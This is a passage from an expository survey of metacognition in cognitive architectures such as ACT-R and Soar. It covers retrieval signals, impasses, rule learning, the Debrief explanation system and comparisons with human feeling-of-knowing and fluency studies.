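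The robot is a simulated vehicle with an arm, in a world of paint buckets and cubes to paint. It learns by experiment what colour results from putting one paint on top of another. Given a desired colour, it activates a suitable belief, remembers where it saw the right bucket, drives there, collects the paint and looks for a cube to use it on. In one run it did not remember a suitable cube, so a unit that represents failure became active and the robot explored until it found such a cube.

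Each of these states is a pattern of activity in simulated populations of neurons. A perception of a blue cube, for example, is a peak of activity at the position for blue in a field of neurons that covers the range of hues. Neighbouring neurons sustain the peak, so it can survive noise or a brief loss of input. This stability also makes error possible, because a peak can persist after the cube has changed colour. When the system acts, it compares the result it predicts with the result it perceives, and ends the action when they match.

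Tekülve and Schöner complain that symbolic approaches treat the link between mental states and the senses as a separate problem. In Rosie, the classifier that connects the symbol for red to the camera is outside the Soar architecture, and the symbol would work just as well for green. In the painting robot, a belief about colours acts through the same fields that receive input from the camera. This gives a more unified account of perception and thought, but the designers still decided which field would receive hue information. The robot can keep an outdated perception, but its wiring alone does not solve the problem of the mislabelled mug.

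Goals are the weakest part of the design. The robot's only desire is a fixed colour value, and Tekülve and Schöner describe its goal states as "entirely trivial and static". Müller suspects that desire is what computers lack, and this robot gives him little reason to change his mind. Searle would also be unlikely to accept that the robot has real intentionality, because its neurons are simulated on an ordinary computer.

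### Rules from language models

Researchers have begun to draw knowledge for these architectures from large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. *CogRec* (2025) presents a Soar agent that recommends products or other items. When the agent reaches an impasse, it sends a description of the problem to a language model, and Soar turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) also uses language models to turn ordinary language into Soar rules.

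According to *NL2CA* (2025), most earlier projects of this kind asked a language model directly what an agent should do in an unfamiliar situation. *NL2CA* instead uses the model to turn people's written accounts of their experience into rules. For robots, *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a Soar design in which a language model translates instructions into the agent's symbols, supplies common-sense knowledge and translates the agent's symbols back into language. The project had done little work on connecting the language model to that particular agent.

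These rules are hard to classify as either typed-in or learned knowledge. CogRec's agent acquires a new rule through Soar's own learning mechanism, but the rule may rest on what the agent was told rather than on anything it observed. One can ask a programmer what she meant by a record she typed in, or trace an NL2CA rule to the person who described the experience. But if a language model itself supplies the advice, perhaps no single person ever had the rule in mind, and any derived meaning it has would come from the many people who wrote the training text.

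Some philosophers think that language models have more than derived meaning to pass on. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that a version of Harnad's problem arises for the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models work with. They argue that some models can solve it, especially those trained further on people's judgments of their answers. In their view, such models have the right causal and historical relations to the world for their internal states to be about things in it. They do not claim that the models understand anything, and they hold that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

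If they are right, a Soar agent might inherit grounded content from a language model, much as "zebra" inherits it from "horse" and "stripes". But that grounding could be lost in the transfer. Suppose a language model gives Rosie the rule that mugs belong in the cupboard. Unless Rosie's symbol for mugs is linked to the camera, the rule will never lead it to put one away. If the symbol is linked and Rosie keeps the rule because it works, the rule starts to acquire its own history, which Dretske and Millikan could both count towards its content.

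## What an ACT-R model can detect about its own processing

Whenever an ACT-R model retrieves a fact or fires a rule, the architecture updates numbers that reflect the fact's past use or how well the rule has worked. These numbers strongly influence what the model does next, but the model's rules cannot read them. The rules can read only a few simple signals about the model's processing, so the case for metacognition in ACT-R depends heavily on what a model can do with those signals.

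### Activation and retrieval

The clerk who ran ACT-R on paper calculated activations with square roots. The general formula is:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …)

B is the fact's base-level activation, each t is the number of seconds since one past use of the fact, and d controls how quickly the effect of a use fades. Anderson and Bothell report that 0.5 has become the default for d, which is why the clerk example uses square roots. The formula is based on a 1991 study by Anderson and Lael Schooler of how an item's past occurrences predict whether someone will need it again. Activation is in effect an estimate of how likely the model is to need the fact.

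A fact's total activation, A, also includes a boost from the current context, because items in the goal pass activation to the facts connected with them. Two more equations convert total activation into behaviour:

probability of retrieval = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

retrieval time = F × e^(−A)

The model can retrieve a fact only if the fact's activation reaches the threshold, τ. Activation varies randomly, by an amount that depends on s, so a fact whose average activation is exactly τ has an even chance of retrieval. If no suitable fact reaches the threshold, the memory module signals a failure after F × e^(−τ), where F converts e^(−τ) into seconds. This is the time the module would have needed to retrieve a fact exactly at the threshold.

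The table compares two facts when there is no noise and no boost from context, d is 0.5, F is 1 second and the threshold is 0. *Run ACT-R Simulation*, a web page for running models, has the same defaults for F and the threshold.

| | Fact used 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago | Fact used once, 4 seconds ago |
|---|---|---|
| Sum inside the logarithm | 1 + 0.316 + 0.1 = 1.416 | 0.5 |
| Activation | about 0.35 | about −0.69 |
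| Result | Retrieval after about 0.71 seconds | Failure after 1 second |
| What the rules can read | The fact and a success signal | A failure signal |

The second fact is still in memory, but retrieving it would take 2 seconds and the search ends after 1. If we add noise with s set to 0.4, a typical value, the model retrieves the first fact about 70% of the time and the second about 15% of the time.

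The times in the table are longer than a realistic model would produce. Anderson and Bothell note that F and the threshold vary a lot between models, but tend to vary together so that a fact at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve. On that basis, the successful retrieval would take about 0.25 seconds and the failed one about 0.35.

### Learning which rule to use

Each rule also has a number, called its utility. When several rules match, ACT-R adds random noise to their utilities and fires the one with the highest total. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) gives the equation that ACT-R 6 uses to learn utilities:

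new utility = old utility + α × (R − old utility)

R is the reward minus the number of seconds between the rule's selection and the reward, and α determines how far each experience moves the utility. Over time, a rule's utility approaches the average value of R.

Suppose a model receives a reward of 5 for each correct sum. One of its rules starts counting immediately, and counting takes 3 seconds, so R is 2. If α is 0.2 and the rule's utility starts at 0, the utility rises to 0.4 after one sum and 0.72 after two, and continues towards 2. A competing rule first tries to retrieve the answer from memory. If the retrieval succeeds after 0.71 seconds, R is about 4.3. If it fails after 1 second and the model then has to count, R is 1. (These figures ignore the 50 milliseconds that each rule takes to fire.) The memory rule will have a higher average R than the counting rule if retrieval succeeds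 on more than about 30% of the sums.

With enough practice, this model usually tries to recall the answer when its memory is reliable enough and counts when it is not, even though none of its rules contains information about how reliable its memory is.

Anderson and Bothell describe a similar case, using an older equation that calculated utility from a rule's estimated chance of success and the time it takes. In a 1964 experiment, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one lit up 90% of the time. The ACT-R model has one rule for each button, and the rules start with equal utilities. The architecture tallies each rule's successes and failures, and the model comes to favour the button that lights up more often, although no rule reads the tallies.

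### Laird's wall

Laird calls numbers like activation and utility metadata, meaning data about the model's data, and describes a "wall" between the data and the metadata. The architecture updates metadata automatically and uses it to retrieve facts, choose rules and learn, but rules cannot test it or directly change it.

After a request to memory, rules can read the retrieved fact, if there is one. They can also test a status signal that shows whether the memory module is busy, has succeeded or has failed, but they cannot change it. According to Laird, such signals are a model's only direct source of information about its current processing.

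A model may need to check whether its memory is busy. Ulm University's *ICCM 15*, a set of online materials on cognitive modelling, includes a model that works out whether a canary is an animal by first finding that it is a bird. The model's opening rule fired whenever there was no judgment yet, even if memory was still searching. This meant the model could send a second request while the first was still running, which caused an error. Making the rule check whether memory was busy fixed the problem.

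Failure signals let a model change its approach. For example, *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, by Fisher, Fegley and colleagues, describes a model that guesses when a retrieval fails.

But the failure signal contains very little information. In the worked example, the model gets the same signal after the same 1-second delay whether it used the fact 4 seconds ago or never learned it. Hart's experiments on feelings of knowing showed that people can often tell these cases apart. Laird suggests that a failed retrieval could produce a different signal when the memory module detects evidence that the fact is stored.

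A success signal is also limited, because it means only that memory returned a chunk. If a request for the number after 5 retrieves the chunk for the number after 6, the signal still indicates success. A rule could catch this mistake by comparing the retrieved chunk with the goal, but it would do so through an ordinary check on the model's data, without using the signal.

Laird asks whether the separation between rules and activation has to be so strict. The architecture could place a retrieved fact's activation in a buffer, where rules could treat it as a rough measure of confidence. The model would then need knowledge about how to interpret the number, since a value such as 0.35 is not high or low by itself. Laird is more wary of letting rules change activation, because this would interfere with the processes that keep it accurate.

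Models can already change activation indirectly by rehearsing. If the model in the example had kept the second fact in a buffer and stored it again 1 second before the retrieval request, the sum inside the logarithm would be 1.5 instead of 0.5. Retrieval would then succeed in about 0.67 seconds.

### Timing a retrieval

Rules cannot read a fact's activation, but a model can estimate it by timing its own retrieval of the fact, because more active facts are retrieved faster. Laird gives this as an example of indirect access to metadata and cites *Discovering skill* (2021), by Anderson, Betts and colleagues. *Discovering skill* is about how people can learn a skill by exploring as well as from instructions.

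A model could time a retrieval with an optional ACT-R module that estimates short intervals. One rule could start the clock when it sends a request, and another could read the clock when the fact arrives and mark the answer as reliable if it took less than, say, 0.8 seconds. The model could not count the seconds the way the adding model counts, because each step of that count needs a retrieval and memory can handle only one at a time. Some ACT-R models of decision-making also use retrieval speed to judge which of two objects scores higher on some measure, choosing the one they retrieve faster.

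Speed is an ambiguous cue, however. In a 1985 experiment that Anderson and Bothell describe, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. They were slower when they had learned three facts about the person and three about the place than when they had learned only one about each. Practice reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

ACT-R explains the delay by assuming that a concept connected to more facts passes less activation to each. With Anderson and Bothell's settings, increasing the number of facts about the person and the place from one to three each lowers activation by about 0.73, which roughly doubles the retrieval time. Practising the sentence only about a quarter as often would have the same effect. A model that measured only the delay could not distinguish too little practice of a fact from too many similar facts.

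A model also cannot infer a rule's utility from timing. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* that every rule takes the same fixed time to fire, so a rule that is much better than its rivals takes as long as one that is only slightly better.

### Stuck models and imagined situations

ACT-R gives a model no signal when none of its rules match. The adding model halted because it lacked the chunk that links 6 to 7. Memory signaled the failed retrieval, but no buffer received a signal that the model was stuck.

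A modeller could write a general rule with a low utility that checks that memory is not busy and usually fires only when no better rule matches. This would be better than reporting every cycle without a matching rule, because the adding model also has no matching rule while it waits for memory. The general rule could restart the task or ask for help, but it would have no information about why the other rules did not match.

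ACT-R doesn't produce a signal when several rules match either, since it picks the one with the highest noisy utility. Soar can create a description of the problem in both situations. Laird imagines combining Soar's way of representing actions with a small working memory like ACT-R's and a buffer for such descriptions. This would allow at least one level of reasoning about reasoning.

Laird and colleagues point out that ACT-R also has no built-in way to mark a situation as hypothetical. Suppose an ACT-R delivery robot has to work out where it would end up if it took the right-hand corridor. It must apply its usual knowledge of the building to the imagined journey without treating that journey as real.

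By convention, modellers reserve a slot in a chunk to show that a situation is imagined. The robot's rules for moving and for reporting deliveries would have to check this slot. If the modeller forgot the check in a reporting rule, the robot could report a delivery it had only imagined.

Reviewing earlier reasoning is also difficult for an ACT-R model. ACT-R stores a buffer's contents when the model clears the buffer, but it does not automatically record what all the buffers held at a given moment. To review its steps later, a model must explicitly record their order, which takes extra processing.

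### Three ways to cope with a poor memory

Three ACT-R models that all end up counting to solve difficult sums may give the same answers, but they detect very different things about their own processing.

The first model relies only on hidden numbers. On sums with large numbers, its rule for trying memory has received less reward than its rule for counting, so it usually counts. Nothing in its working memory represents a memory failure. ACT-R's Controller module works similarly. *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds* explains that the module tunes the timing and other settings of actions without storing experiences in declarative memory, and compares this to the unconscious adjustments people make when learning to move skilfully.

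The second model tries to retrieve the answer to every sum from memory and has a rule that starts counting when retrieval fails. The rule responds to a signal in working memory that depends on an event in the model's own processing. This model detects its retrieval failures, but it does not need any general information about its memory, and it will try retrieval again on the next difficult sum.

The third model stores a chunk stating that it usually fails to recall sums above 10. When asked for 8 plus 7, it retrieves this chunk and starts counting without trying to recall the answer. This is explicit reasoning about memory, because the model uses a stored statement about its own abilities. It could combine the statement with other information, such as a time limit. The statement could become false if the model's memory improved with practice.

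Laird and colleagues give a more elaborate example of explicit reasoning, in which a hypothetical agent plays the word game Wordle. The agent retrieves "tripe" as a possible answer, with a signal that the word is uncommon. It cannot recall a specific game in which "tripe" was the answer, but another signal indicates that the word is very familiar. It reasons that an uncommon word would probably be so familiar only if it had been an answer before, so it rejects the word. ACT-R's standard status signals do not include familiarity. An ACT-R model could try to estimate familiarity from retrieval speed, but retrieval speed is an ambiguous signal.

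Inspecting a model can show which of these mechanisms it uses. If removing a rule that tests for failure stops the model from switching to counting, the model was responding to a signal. If removing a chunk about the model's memory changes its strategy, the model was using explicit knowledge. Almost any model that learns utilities can adapt to an unreliable memory, so adaptation alone is poor evidence that a model represents anything about its memory.

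### Has metacognition in ACT-R received little attention?

When his comparison appeared in conference proceedings in November 2021, Laird called metacognition "relatively unexplored in ACT-R". *The Computational Mechanisms of Detached Mindfulness* (2024) cites earlier research by Reitter in 2010 and by Anderson and Fincham in 2014 that modelled theories of metacognition in ACT-R.

*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) begins to fill the gap. It presents a theory of how people get better at monitoring and controlling their own minds, with working computational models. The theory extends Anderson's account of how people learn other skills. People begin with explicit instructions, such as how to direct their attention, and practice gradually turns these into automatic routines. Conway-Smith applies the theory to attention training, emotion regulation and detached mindfulness, the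 practice of observing thoughts and feelings without reacting to them. But Conway-Smith writes that researchers have rarely modelled metacognition as a learnable skill in this kind of architecture, so Laird's remark still seems fair.

Some of this work gives rules more information than Laird describes. *The Computational Mechanisms of Detached Mindfulness* reports that ACT-R researchers have modelled feelings as "metadata" in working memory, where they can prompt rules to act. Laird uses "metadata" for numbers that never enter working memory. A feeling that rules can respond to is therefore closer to a status signal than to activation as Laird describes it.

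Conway-Smith's theory also implies that the way a model monitors itself can change with practice. ACT-R could produce such a change by combining two rules that fire in sequence into one that skips the memory retrieval between them. Suppose a model's goal chunk records that it could not recall a sum. One rule retrieves the advice "when you cannot remember, count", and a second rule follows it. ACT-R can combine these into a new rule that starts counting as soon as the failure is recorded. The new rule's utility starts low and rises each time ACT-R creates the same rule again, until the model uses it instead of the original pair. The model then no longer retrieves the advice, although it remains in declarative memory.

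## What Soar does when it cannot choose

Unlike ACT-R, Soar adds a description of the problem to working memory when it cannot decide what to do next. The agent's rules can use this description to reason about the problem before the agent acts.

### The decision cycle and its failures

Each cycle begins when new perceptions and the results of memory searches enter working memory. Rules then fire in parallel. Some draw conclusions, such as that an object is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators or compare those already proposed. As Laird explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), these results last only while the rules' conditions hold, so a robot's proposal to drive forward disappears when an obstacle comes into range. When the rules stop producing changes, a fixed procedure uses the comparisons, which Soar calls preferences, to select one operator,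 and more rules carry it out.

A preference can reject an operator, mark it as best or worst, or rank it above or equal to another. It can also be a number that estimates future reward. Soar adjusts these numbers with experience, much as ACT-R adjusts utilities, and uses them only when the other preferences do not settle the choice.

If the procedure cannot select a new operator, Soar has reached an impasse. The examples below use the delivery robot.

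| Impasse | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | The robot meets a locked door and has no rules about locked doors |
| Tie | Rules propose several operators, and the preferences do not single one out | No rule compares the left and right corridors |
| Conflict | The preferences contradict each other | One rule ranks left above right, and another ranks right above left |
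| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next | The robot has selected "fetch the parcel" but has no rule that does this in one step |

An operator no-change often doesn't mean that anything has failed. The robot may still be driving, in which case it only has to wait. Programmers also use this impasse to break up large tasks. For "fetch", they write rules that respond to the impasse by proposing smaller steps, such as finding the object and going to it, rather than rules that carry out "fetch" directly.

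### Three moves and a tie

The Soar manual uses a task with three blocks, in which the goal is a tower with A on B, B on C and C on the table. The manual's program starts with all three blocks on the table and lets Soar choose at random among the six possible moves, so no tie arises. Suppose instead that the program doesn't allow random choices and that A starts on top of C, with B beside them on the table. Only a block with nothing on it can move, so rules propose three moves: A to the table, A onto B, and B onto A. No rule compares these moves, so the result is a tie.

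Soar responds by creating a substate, whose contents include the following.

| Part of the substate | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of impasse | Tie |
| Tied items | A to the table; A onto B; B onto A |
| State above | A link to the original state, with the blocks and the three proposals |

Only the architecture can write or change these entries. The agent's rules determine what happens next. One rule responds to the word "tie" by proposing a trial of each tied move, and another sets the order of the trials. Without an order, choosing a trial would produce a second tie, and Soar would create another substate below the first. For each trial, the agent makes an internal copy of the blocks' positions and changes only the copy. Another rule then checks whether B could go straight onto C.

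| Move tried on the copy | Result | Can B go onto C next? | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B onto A | B on A, A on C | No, A is in the way | 4 |
| A onto B | A on B, C alone | No, B is under A | 3 |
| A to the table | All three on the table | Yes | 2 |

The moves in the last column confirm that the agent's simple check picks the right move, though the agent does not count them itself. After the agent tries out moving A to the table, a rule creates a preference that marks this move as best. The preference applies in the state above, so Soar can now select the move. This ends the impasse, and Soar deletes the substate along with the copies.

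An impasse can also end without any reasoning. If someone took B away during the trials, the only possible move would be to put A on the table. The tie would disappear, and Soar would delete the substate before the trials were finished.

### The rule that replaces the trials

Soar can also learn a rule from the successful trial. It works backwards from the new preference through the rule firings that led to it, and collects the facts in the state above that those firings relied on. These facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the preference becomes its action. In this case the learned rule is roughly: if the goal is the tower, A is on C, C is on the table, B is clear and there is a proposal to move A to the table, then mark that move as best.

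The rule contains nothing about a tie, because the word "tie" was in the substate and the rule's conditions come from the state above. It also omits the two unsuccessful trials, which did not contribute to the preference. The rule would still match with a fourth block elsewhere on the table, since none of the reasoning depended on there being only three.

According to the Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, Soar builds the rule as soon as the substate produces its result, although users have to switch this kind of learning on. The next time the agent finds A on C and B clear, the rule fires and Soar selects the move without an impasse. Soar needs only one experience to learn the rule, whereas ACT-R usually needs several.

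Practice therefore removes the step in which the agent responds to its own indecision. A researcher who watched only the practised agent would see good moves and no self-monitoring. The same is true of ACT-R when it combines two rules and skips a retrieval, but Soar's learning can replace a much longer stretch of reasoning with a single rule.

### Is the tie about the agent or the blocks?

By Newell and Simon's standard, the word "tie" in the substate designates a failure of selection, much as the signal for a failed retrieval designates a failure of memory. It does not describe anything on the table. The blocks can be in exactly the same positions before and after learning, yet Soar generates a tie only before, because the agent's knowledge has changed. The items listed with the tie are also possible actions of the agent, not blocks.

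One objection is that the agent did not work out that it was stuck. Fixed machinery wrote the entry, using four kinds of impasse that the agent cannot add to or change. On this view, "tie" is like a car's oil light, which comes on when the pressure drops without the car understanding what oil is.

The comparison with an oil light shows that Soar's signal is crude, but an oil light is still about oil pressure if it is about anything. A driver has to interpret the light, whereas the agent's own rules respond to the tie. The crudeness does matter, because Soar reports an operator no-change both when the robot doesn't know how to fetch a parcel and when it only needs to keep driving, and the agent cannot distinguish these cases from that entry alone.

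A more serious objection is that most of the work in the substate concerns the blocks. The agent copies their positions, tries moves on the copy and checks whether B can reach C. It then learns a rule about blocks. Only the first step, in which a rule responds to the tie by proposing to compare the tied moves, concerns the agent's own decision-making. A substate for "fetch" may contain even less about decision-making, and may be little more than a list of smaller jobs.

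The substate is therefore partly about Soar's reasoning and partly about the task, and how much of each depends on the agent's rules. If a programmer deleted the rule that responds to ties, Soar would still write the word "tie", but no rule would propose a trial. The substate would reach an impasse of its own, and so would the one below it. The architecture detects the failure for every agent, but an agent needs suitable knowledge to respond.

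### Meta-levels and what they can read

Soar's creators described this machinery in terms of meta-levels from early on. Laird cites *Meta-levels in Soar*, a 1986 workshop paper by Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell, when he explains that substates take an agent from fast, parallel rules to slower, more reflective reasoning. *SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) states the general principle that any decision can be an object of goal-oriented attention, including decisions inside a substate. An agent that cannot decide how to judge a trial can reason about that in a further substate, with the same rules and cycle.

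Maes, in *Computational reflection*, defines reflection as a system's reasoning about itself, which may also affect the system. A substate clearly affects the system, since it determines the next action and can add a permanent rule. It is less clear how far the agent reasons about itself, because rules that fire in a substate can read everything in the states above, including the goal and the competing operators, but cannot read the agent's rules. The blocks agent can therefore register that three moves are tied, but it cannot search its procedural memory and find that it lacks a rule for comparing them.

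Laird rates Soar's metacognition as "partial". He says the built-in part is aimed at reasoning about action, and that agents need additional knowledge, which many lack, to reason about things like what they know. He answers "no" to whether Soar has a sense of self, because its agents contain no explicit representation of themselves.

### Remembering a decision without the reasoning

Soar deletes a substate when its impasse ends, so an agent needs another record to review an old decision. Soar's episodic memory stores a snapshot of working memory after every decision. A rule can request an episode by giving a partial description of it, and the agent can then step forwards or backwards through the neighbouring episodes to replay what happened.

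Laird reports that Soar agents have reviewed their past behaviour in this way and learned from a single experience new rules for proposing and comparing actions. Laird and colleagues imagine a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator and shuts the door after each item. When its instructor asks it to do better, the robot replays the task and finds that it keeps returning to the same situation, with the door shut and more food to store. It learns to leave the door open until all the food is stored.

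However, the snapshots include only the top state, not the substates. The blocks agent could later recall that A was on C and that it moved A to the table, but not that it had been stuck or had tried two worse moves first. Unless one of its rules had copied a note about the tie into the top state, its record of the decision would be the same as if it had known the answer all along.

### Recognising a word before searching for it

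Rosenbloom and colleagues distinguished two things an agent should know about its past: whether something has occurred before, and what occurred. An agent can learn both by searching its memory, but the search takes time and may find nothing. Hart's work on feelings of knowing showed that people often seem to know in advance whether a search is worthwhile.

*Functional Interactions between Memory and Recognition Judgments* (Li, Derbinsky and Laird, 2012) describes a version of Soar with a simple form of this ability. The architecture marked each new item in working memory as recognised or not, making a separate judgment for each of Soar's memories from the indexes they already keep for fast searches. Semantic memory, which holds facts, recognised a word that the agent had stored in any context, while episodic memory recognised it only in a familiar context.

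The task was to identify the meanings of 91,046 words in English sentences. "Ran", for instance, means different things in "He ran the race" and "He ran the code". The agent started with no meanings in memory and received the correct answer after each attempt. For each word, it first looked in episodic memory for the same word in the same grammatical position. If that failed, it looked in semantic memory for the word in any position. Li and colleagues compared an agent that always searched with one that searched a memory only if that memory recognised the word.

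| | Always searches | Searches only if it recognises the word |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of episodic memory | 91,046 | 29,073 |
| Searches of semantic memory | 61,972 | 44,776 |
| Correct meanings | 44.7% | 44.7% |

Recognition cut the total number of searches by about half without reducing accuracy. The agent benefited from having information about its own memory. ACT-R's standard signals could not provide this benefit, because they indicate a failure only after the search. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig's ACT-R model of recognition, which counts an item as recognised if the model retrieves it and therefore has to search memory before it can determine whether to search.

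The signal never wrongly predicted the outcome of a search in this experiment, but its reliability depended on how the programmers represented the sentences. With an earlier representation, up to 38.6% of its judgments were false positives. The signal also predicted only whether a search would find something. After learning "ran" from the sentence about the race, the agent would recognise the word in the sentence about code, and its search would retrieve the wrong meaning.

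The agent received only a yes or a no. It could not inspect the counts and indexes behind the judgment, and it had no indication of how often or when it had met the word. Computing the judgments raised the average decision time from 0.436 to 0.458 milliseconds, but putting even these yes-or-no answers in working memory, where rules could read them, raised it to 1.09 milliseconds. This slowdown is a practical reason, apart from any theory of the mind, for an architecture to keep most information about its own processing away from its rules.

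### A simulated pilot that explains itself

The most ambitious of these projects tried to get an agent to give reasons for its own actions. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an addition to a Soar agent that flew a simulated fighter plane. After a mission, a user could pick an event from the agent's summary and ask why it happened. In one case, the agent had found an unknown aircraft, confirmed that it was hostile and shot it down, and the user asked why it had started using its weapons.

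The obvious method would be to look up the rules that produced the decision. Soar doesn't allow this, and Johnson says that its designers intended the restriction to reflect people's difficulty in introspecting on their own memory processes. Debrief found the reasons by experiment instead:

1. It recalled the situation in which the agent made the decision. Soar had no separate episodic memory at the time, so Debrief recorded changes in working memory during the flight and stored them as learned rules.
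2. It ran the decision again in an internal simulation, disconnected from the plane's sensors and controls, and checked that the agent chose the same action.
3. It removed one feature of the situation and ran the decision again. If the agent now chose something else, Debrief counted the feature as a reason.
4. It repeated this for the other features, and also noted what the agent would have done in their absence.

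Debrief needed seven simulations of altered situations to explain the agent's decision to use weapons. Two established that the other aircraft mattered, and five found which facts about it mattered, such as that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the agent might have flown closer first under slightly different circumstances. Soar learned rules from these simulations, so explaining a similar decision later took fewer simulations.

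Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event. Johnson showed it to fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve, who found the explanations very helpful for checking the agent's behaviour. They often wanted to ask about the agent's beliefs as well as its actions, so Johnson added explanations of those too. He does not report how often the explanations were correct, so the pilots' reaction is better evidence that Debrief was useful than that it was accurate.

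Debrief's explanations are still worth taking seriously because it tested whether each feature made a difference to the agent's own choice. A program without such tests could produce plausible reasons for an action that had no connection to what caused it. The agent could run these experiments internally, on itself, much as a scientist would experiment on an unfamiliar machine.

Johnson notes that Debrief may miss a reason that is the absence of something, such as there being no friendly aircraft nearby, unless the programmer has represented the absence explicitly. Removing features one at a time could also hide a reason when either of two features would have been enough, because removing just one leaves the choice unchanged. The replay also uses the agent's current rules, so if the agent has learned new ones since the flight, Debrief may find good reasons for the action that played no part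 in the original decision.

Debrief's explanations also leave out how the agent decided. For the blocks agent, it might well report that the agent moved A to the table because A was on C. It would give the same explanation whether the agent had needed three trials to choose that move or had selected it immediately with a learned rule.

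## Comparisons with human metacognitive judgments and brain activity

Researchers can learn how a program detects a failure by inspecting it. To learn whether people detect their own failures in the same way, they compare models with people's judgments, response times and brain activity. Most of this work uses ACT-R, as one would expect from the two projects' aims, and only a small part of it concerns what people know about their own minds.

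### Feelings of knowing, confidence and learning

Laird lists feelings of knowing and judgments of how hard something is to learn among the abilities that ACT-R and Soar may be missing. He suggests that an agent might judge difficulty by recalling how hard it found similar things in the past. A modeller has to add something to the standard architectures before they can predict what people will say in either case.

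In 1997, Christian Schunn, Lynne Reder and colleagues used a model called source activation confusion, which is related to ACT-R but separate from it, to explain how people choose between recalling an answer and calculating it. They describe earlier experiments by Reder in which people were more likely to search their memories if retrieval had worked on other problems, if someone had told them it would work, or if they had recently seen parts of the question. Seeing part of a question doesn't store the answer, so in the model the feeling of knowing comes from the problem's familiarity, and a familiar problem can prompt a search even when there is no answer in memory. ACT-R could possibly be extended to work this way, but a model would have to base its choice on something like the problem's activation, which ACT-R's rules cannot access.

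Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, argues instead that people base their feeling of knowing on how much partial information comes to mind when they search for an answer, such as a first letter or a related name. The feeling is only as accurate as that information. "Sydney" comes to mind easily when people try to name Australia's capital, so the question should produce a strong feeling of knowing even in people who never learned the right answer.

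Familiarity is available before a search begins, while partial information comes from the search itself. ACT-R's failure signal contains neither. Soar's experimental recognition signal is closer to familiarity, but it is only yes or no, while people report degrees of a feeling of knowing. The human data are also hard to interpret, because a long search may lead people to report a strong feeling of knowing, rather than the feeling leading them to search longer.

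Judgments of learning look easier to model. People who wait a while before predicting whether they will remember an item may try to recall it and judge by the result. An ACT-R model could do the same with its success signal, and modellers have proposed using retrieval time as a measure of confidence. Barbara Spellman and Robert Bjork pointed out in 1992 that a successful attempt also strengthens the memory, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. ACT-R's existing equations could reproduce this effect, since activation rises with use. This makes such a model worth trying, but doesn't yet show that it would match human data.

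Psychologists can also model these judgments without a cognitive architecture. Jang, Wallsten and Huber, in *A Stochastic Detection and Retrieval Model for the Study of Metacognition*, separate the variability of people's retrieval from the variability of their confidence, and measure how far the two draw on different information. Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto (2025), in *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences*, found in two experiments that people's confidence ratings better distinguished right answers from wrong ones when they had these experiences. Both projects build on signal detection theory, which treats a judgment as a comparison between a noisy quantity and a cut-off. Their models have no goals, buffers or rules, so if an ACT-R model fitted the same ratings no better, its fit would give little reason to believe in those parts of ACT-R.

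### Judging by the speed of recall

Retrieval speed is the best-tested link between ACT-R and human self-monitoring. In 2005 Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig built an ACT-R model that estimates which of two cities is larger. If it recognises both, it picks the one it retrieves faster. This can work because people read and hear more about large cities, so their names have higher activation and are retrieved faster.

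In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) tested the theoretical work from 2005 on people. In their first experiment, 160 students pressed a key to show whether they recognised each name on a screen, and the researchers checked whether faster recognition went with larger populations, company revenues or record sales. In the second, students recognised two names in turn and then said which they had recognised faster. In the third, 80 students chose which of two names ranked higher. The table leaves out pairs whose recognition times differed by less than a tenth of a second.

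| | US cities | German companies | Music artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name recognised faster really did rank higher | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| Students could tell which name they had recognised faster | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| Students chose the name they had recognised faster | 74% | 63% | 68% |

The middle row is the most direct evidence of metacognition, because the students were reporting on their own processing and were usually right. Their accuracy was only 53%, barely better than guessing, when the times differed by less than a tenth of a second, but it rose to at least 86% when they differed by more than 0.7 seconds.

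The students' choices in the bottom row concern cities, companies and musicians, not their own minds, even if a feeling of speed influenced them. Hertwig and colleagues did not tune any ACT-R parameters to produce this agreement. They took the method's only setting, the tenth of a second below which people can only guess, from earlier research on how people perceive time.

The agreement could also arise because someone who recognises Chicago faster than Fresno probably knows more about Chicago, and could use that knowledge to choose it. Hertwig and colleagues therefore ran a fourth experiment in which they altered how fluently people retrieved the names, and people's choices were in line with the change. This supports the claim that people use retrieval speed. It supports ACT-R less directly, because one can state the rule "choose the name that comes to mind faster" without ACT-R. ACT-R adds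 an explanation of why retrieval speed indicates something about a city's size.

### Skills that tune themselves

Recent ACT-R work on skill uses models that adjust their own settings. Anderson and colleagues (2019) added the Controller module to ACT-R for video games in which players need precise timing. A model might, for example, try different waits between two shots and learn to favour those that work. Across two experiments, a single model with the same parameter settings simulated how people learned three games. This is a harder test than fitting each game separately, because a value that fits human learning in one game could fit it poorly in another.

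*Discovering skill* (2021), by Anderson and colleagues, extended this theory to learning by exploration. *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds* (2021) tested the Controller with Auto Orbit, a game in which players alternate turns and shots to inflate balloons and burst them before they deflate. The researchers changed the game's speed and measured players' performance and the details of their actions. *An Integrated Model of Collaborative Skill Acquisition* (2023) applied ACT-R to pairs of players who could not communicate, and its model reproduced the course of their learning.

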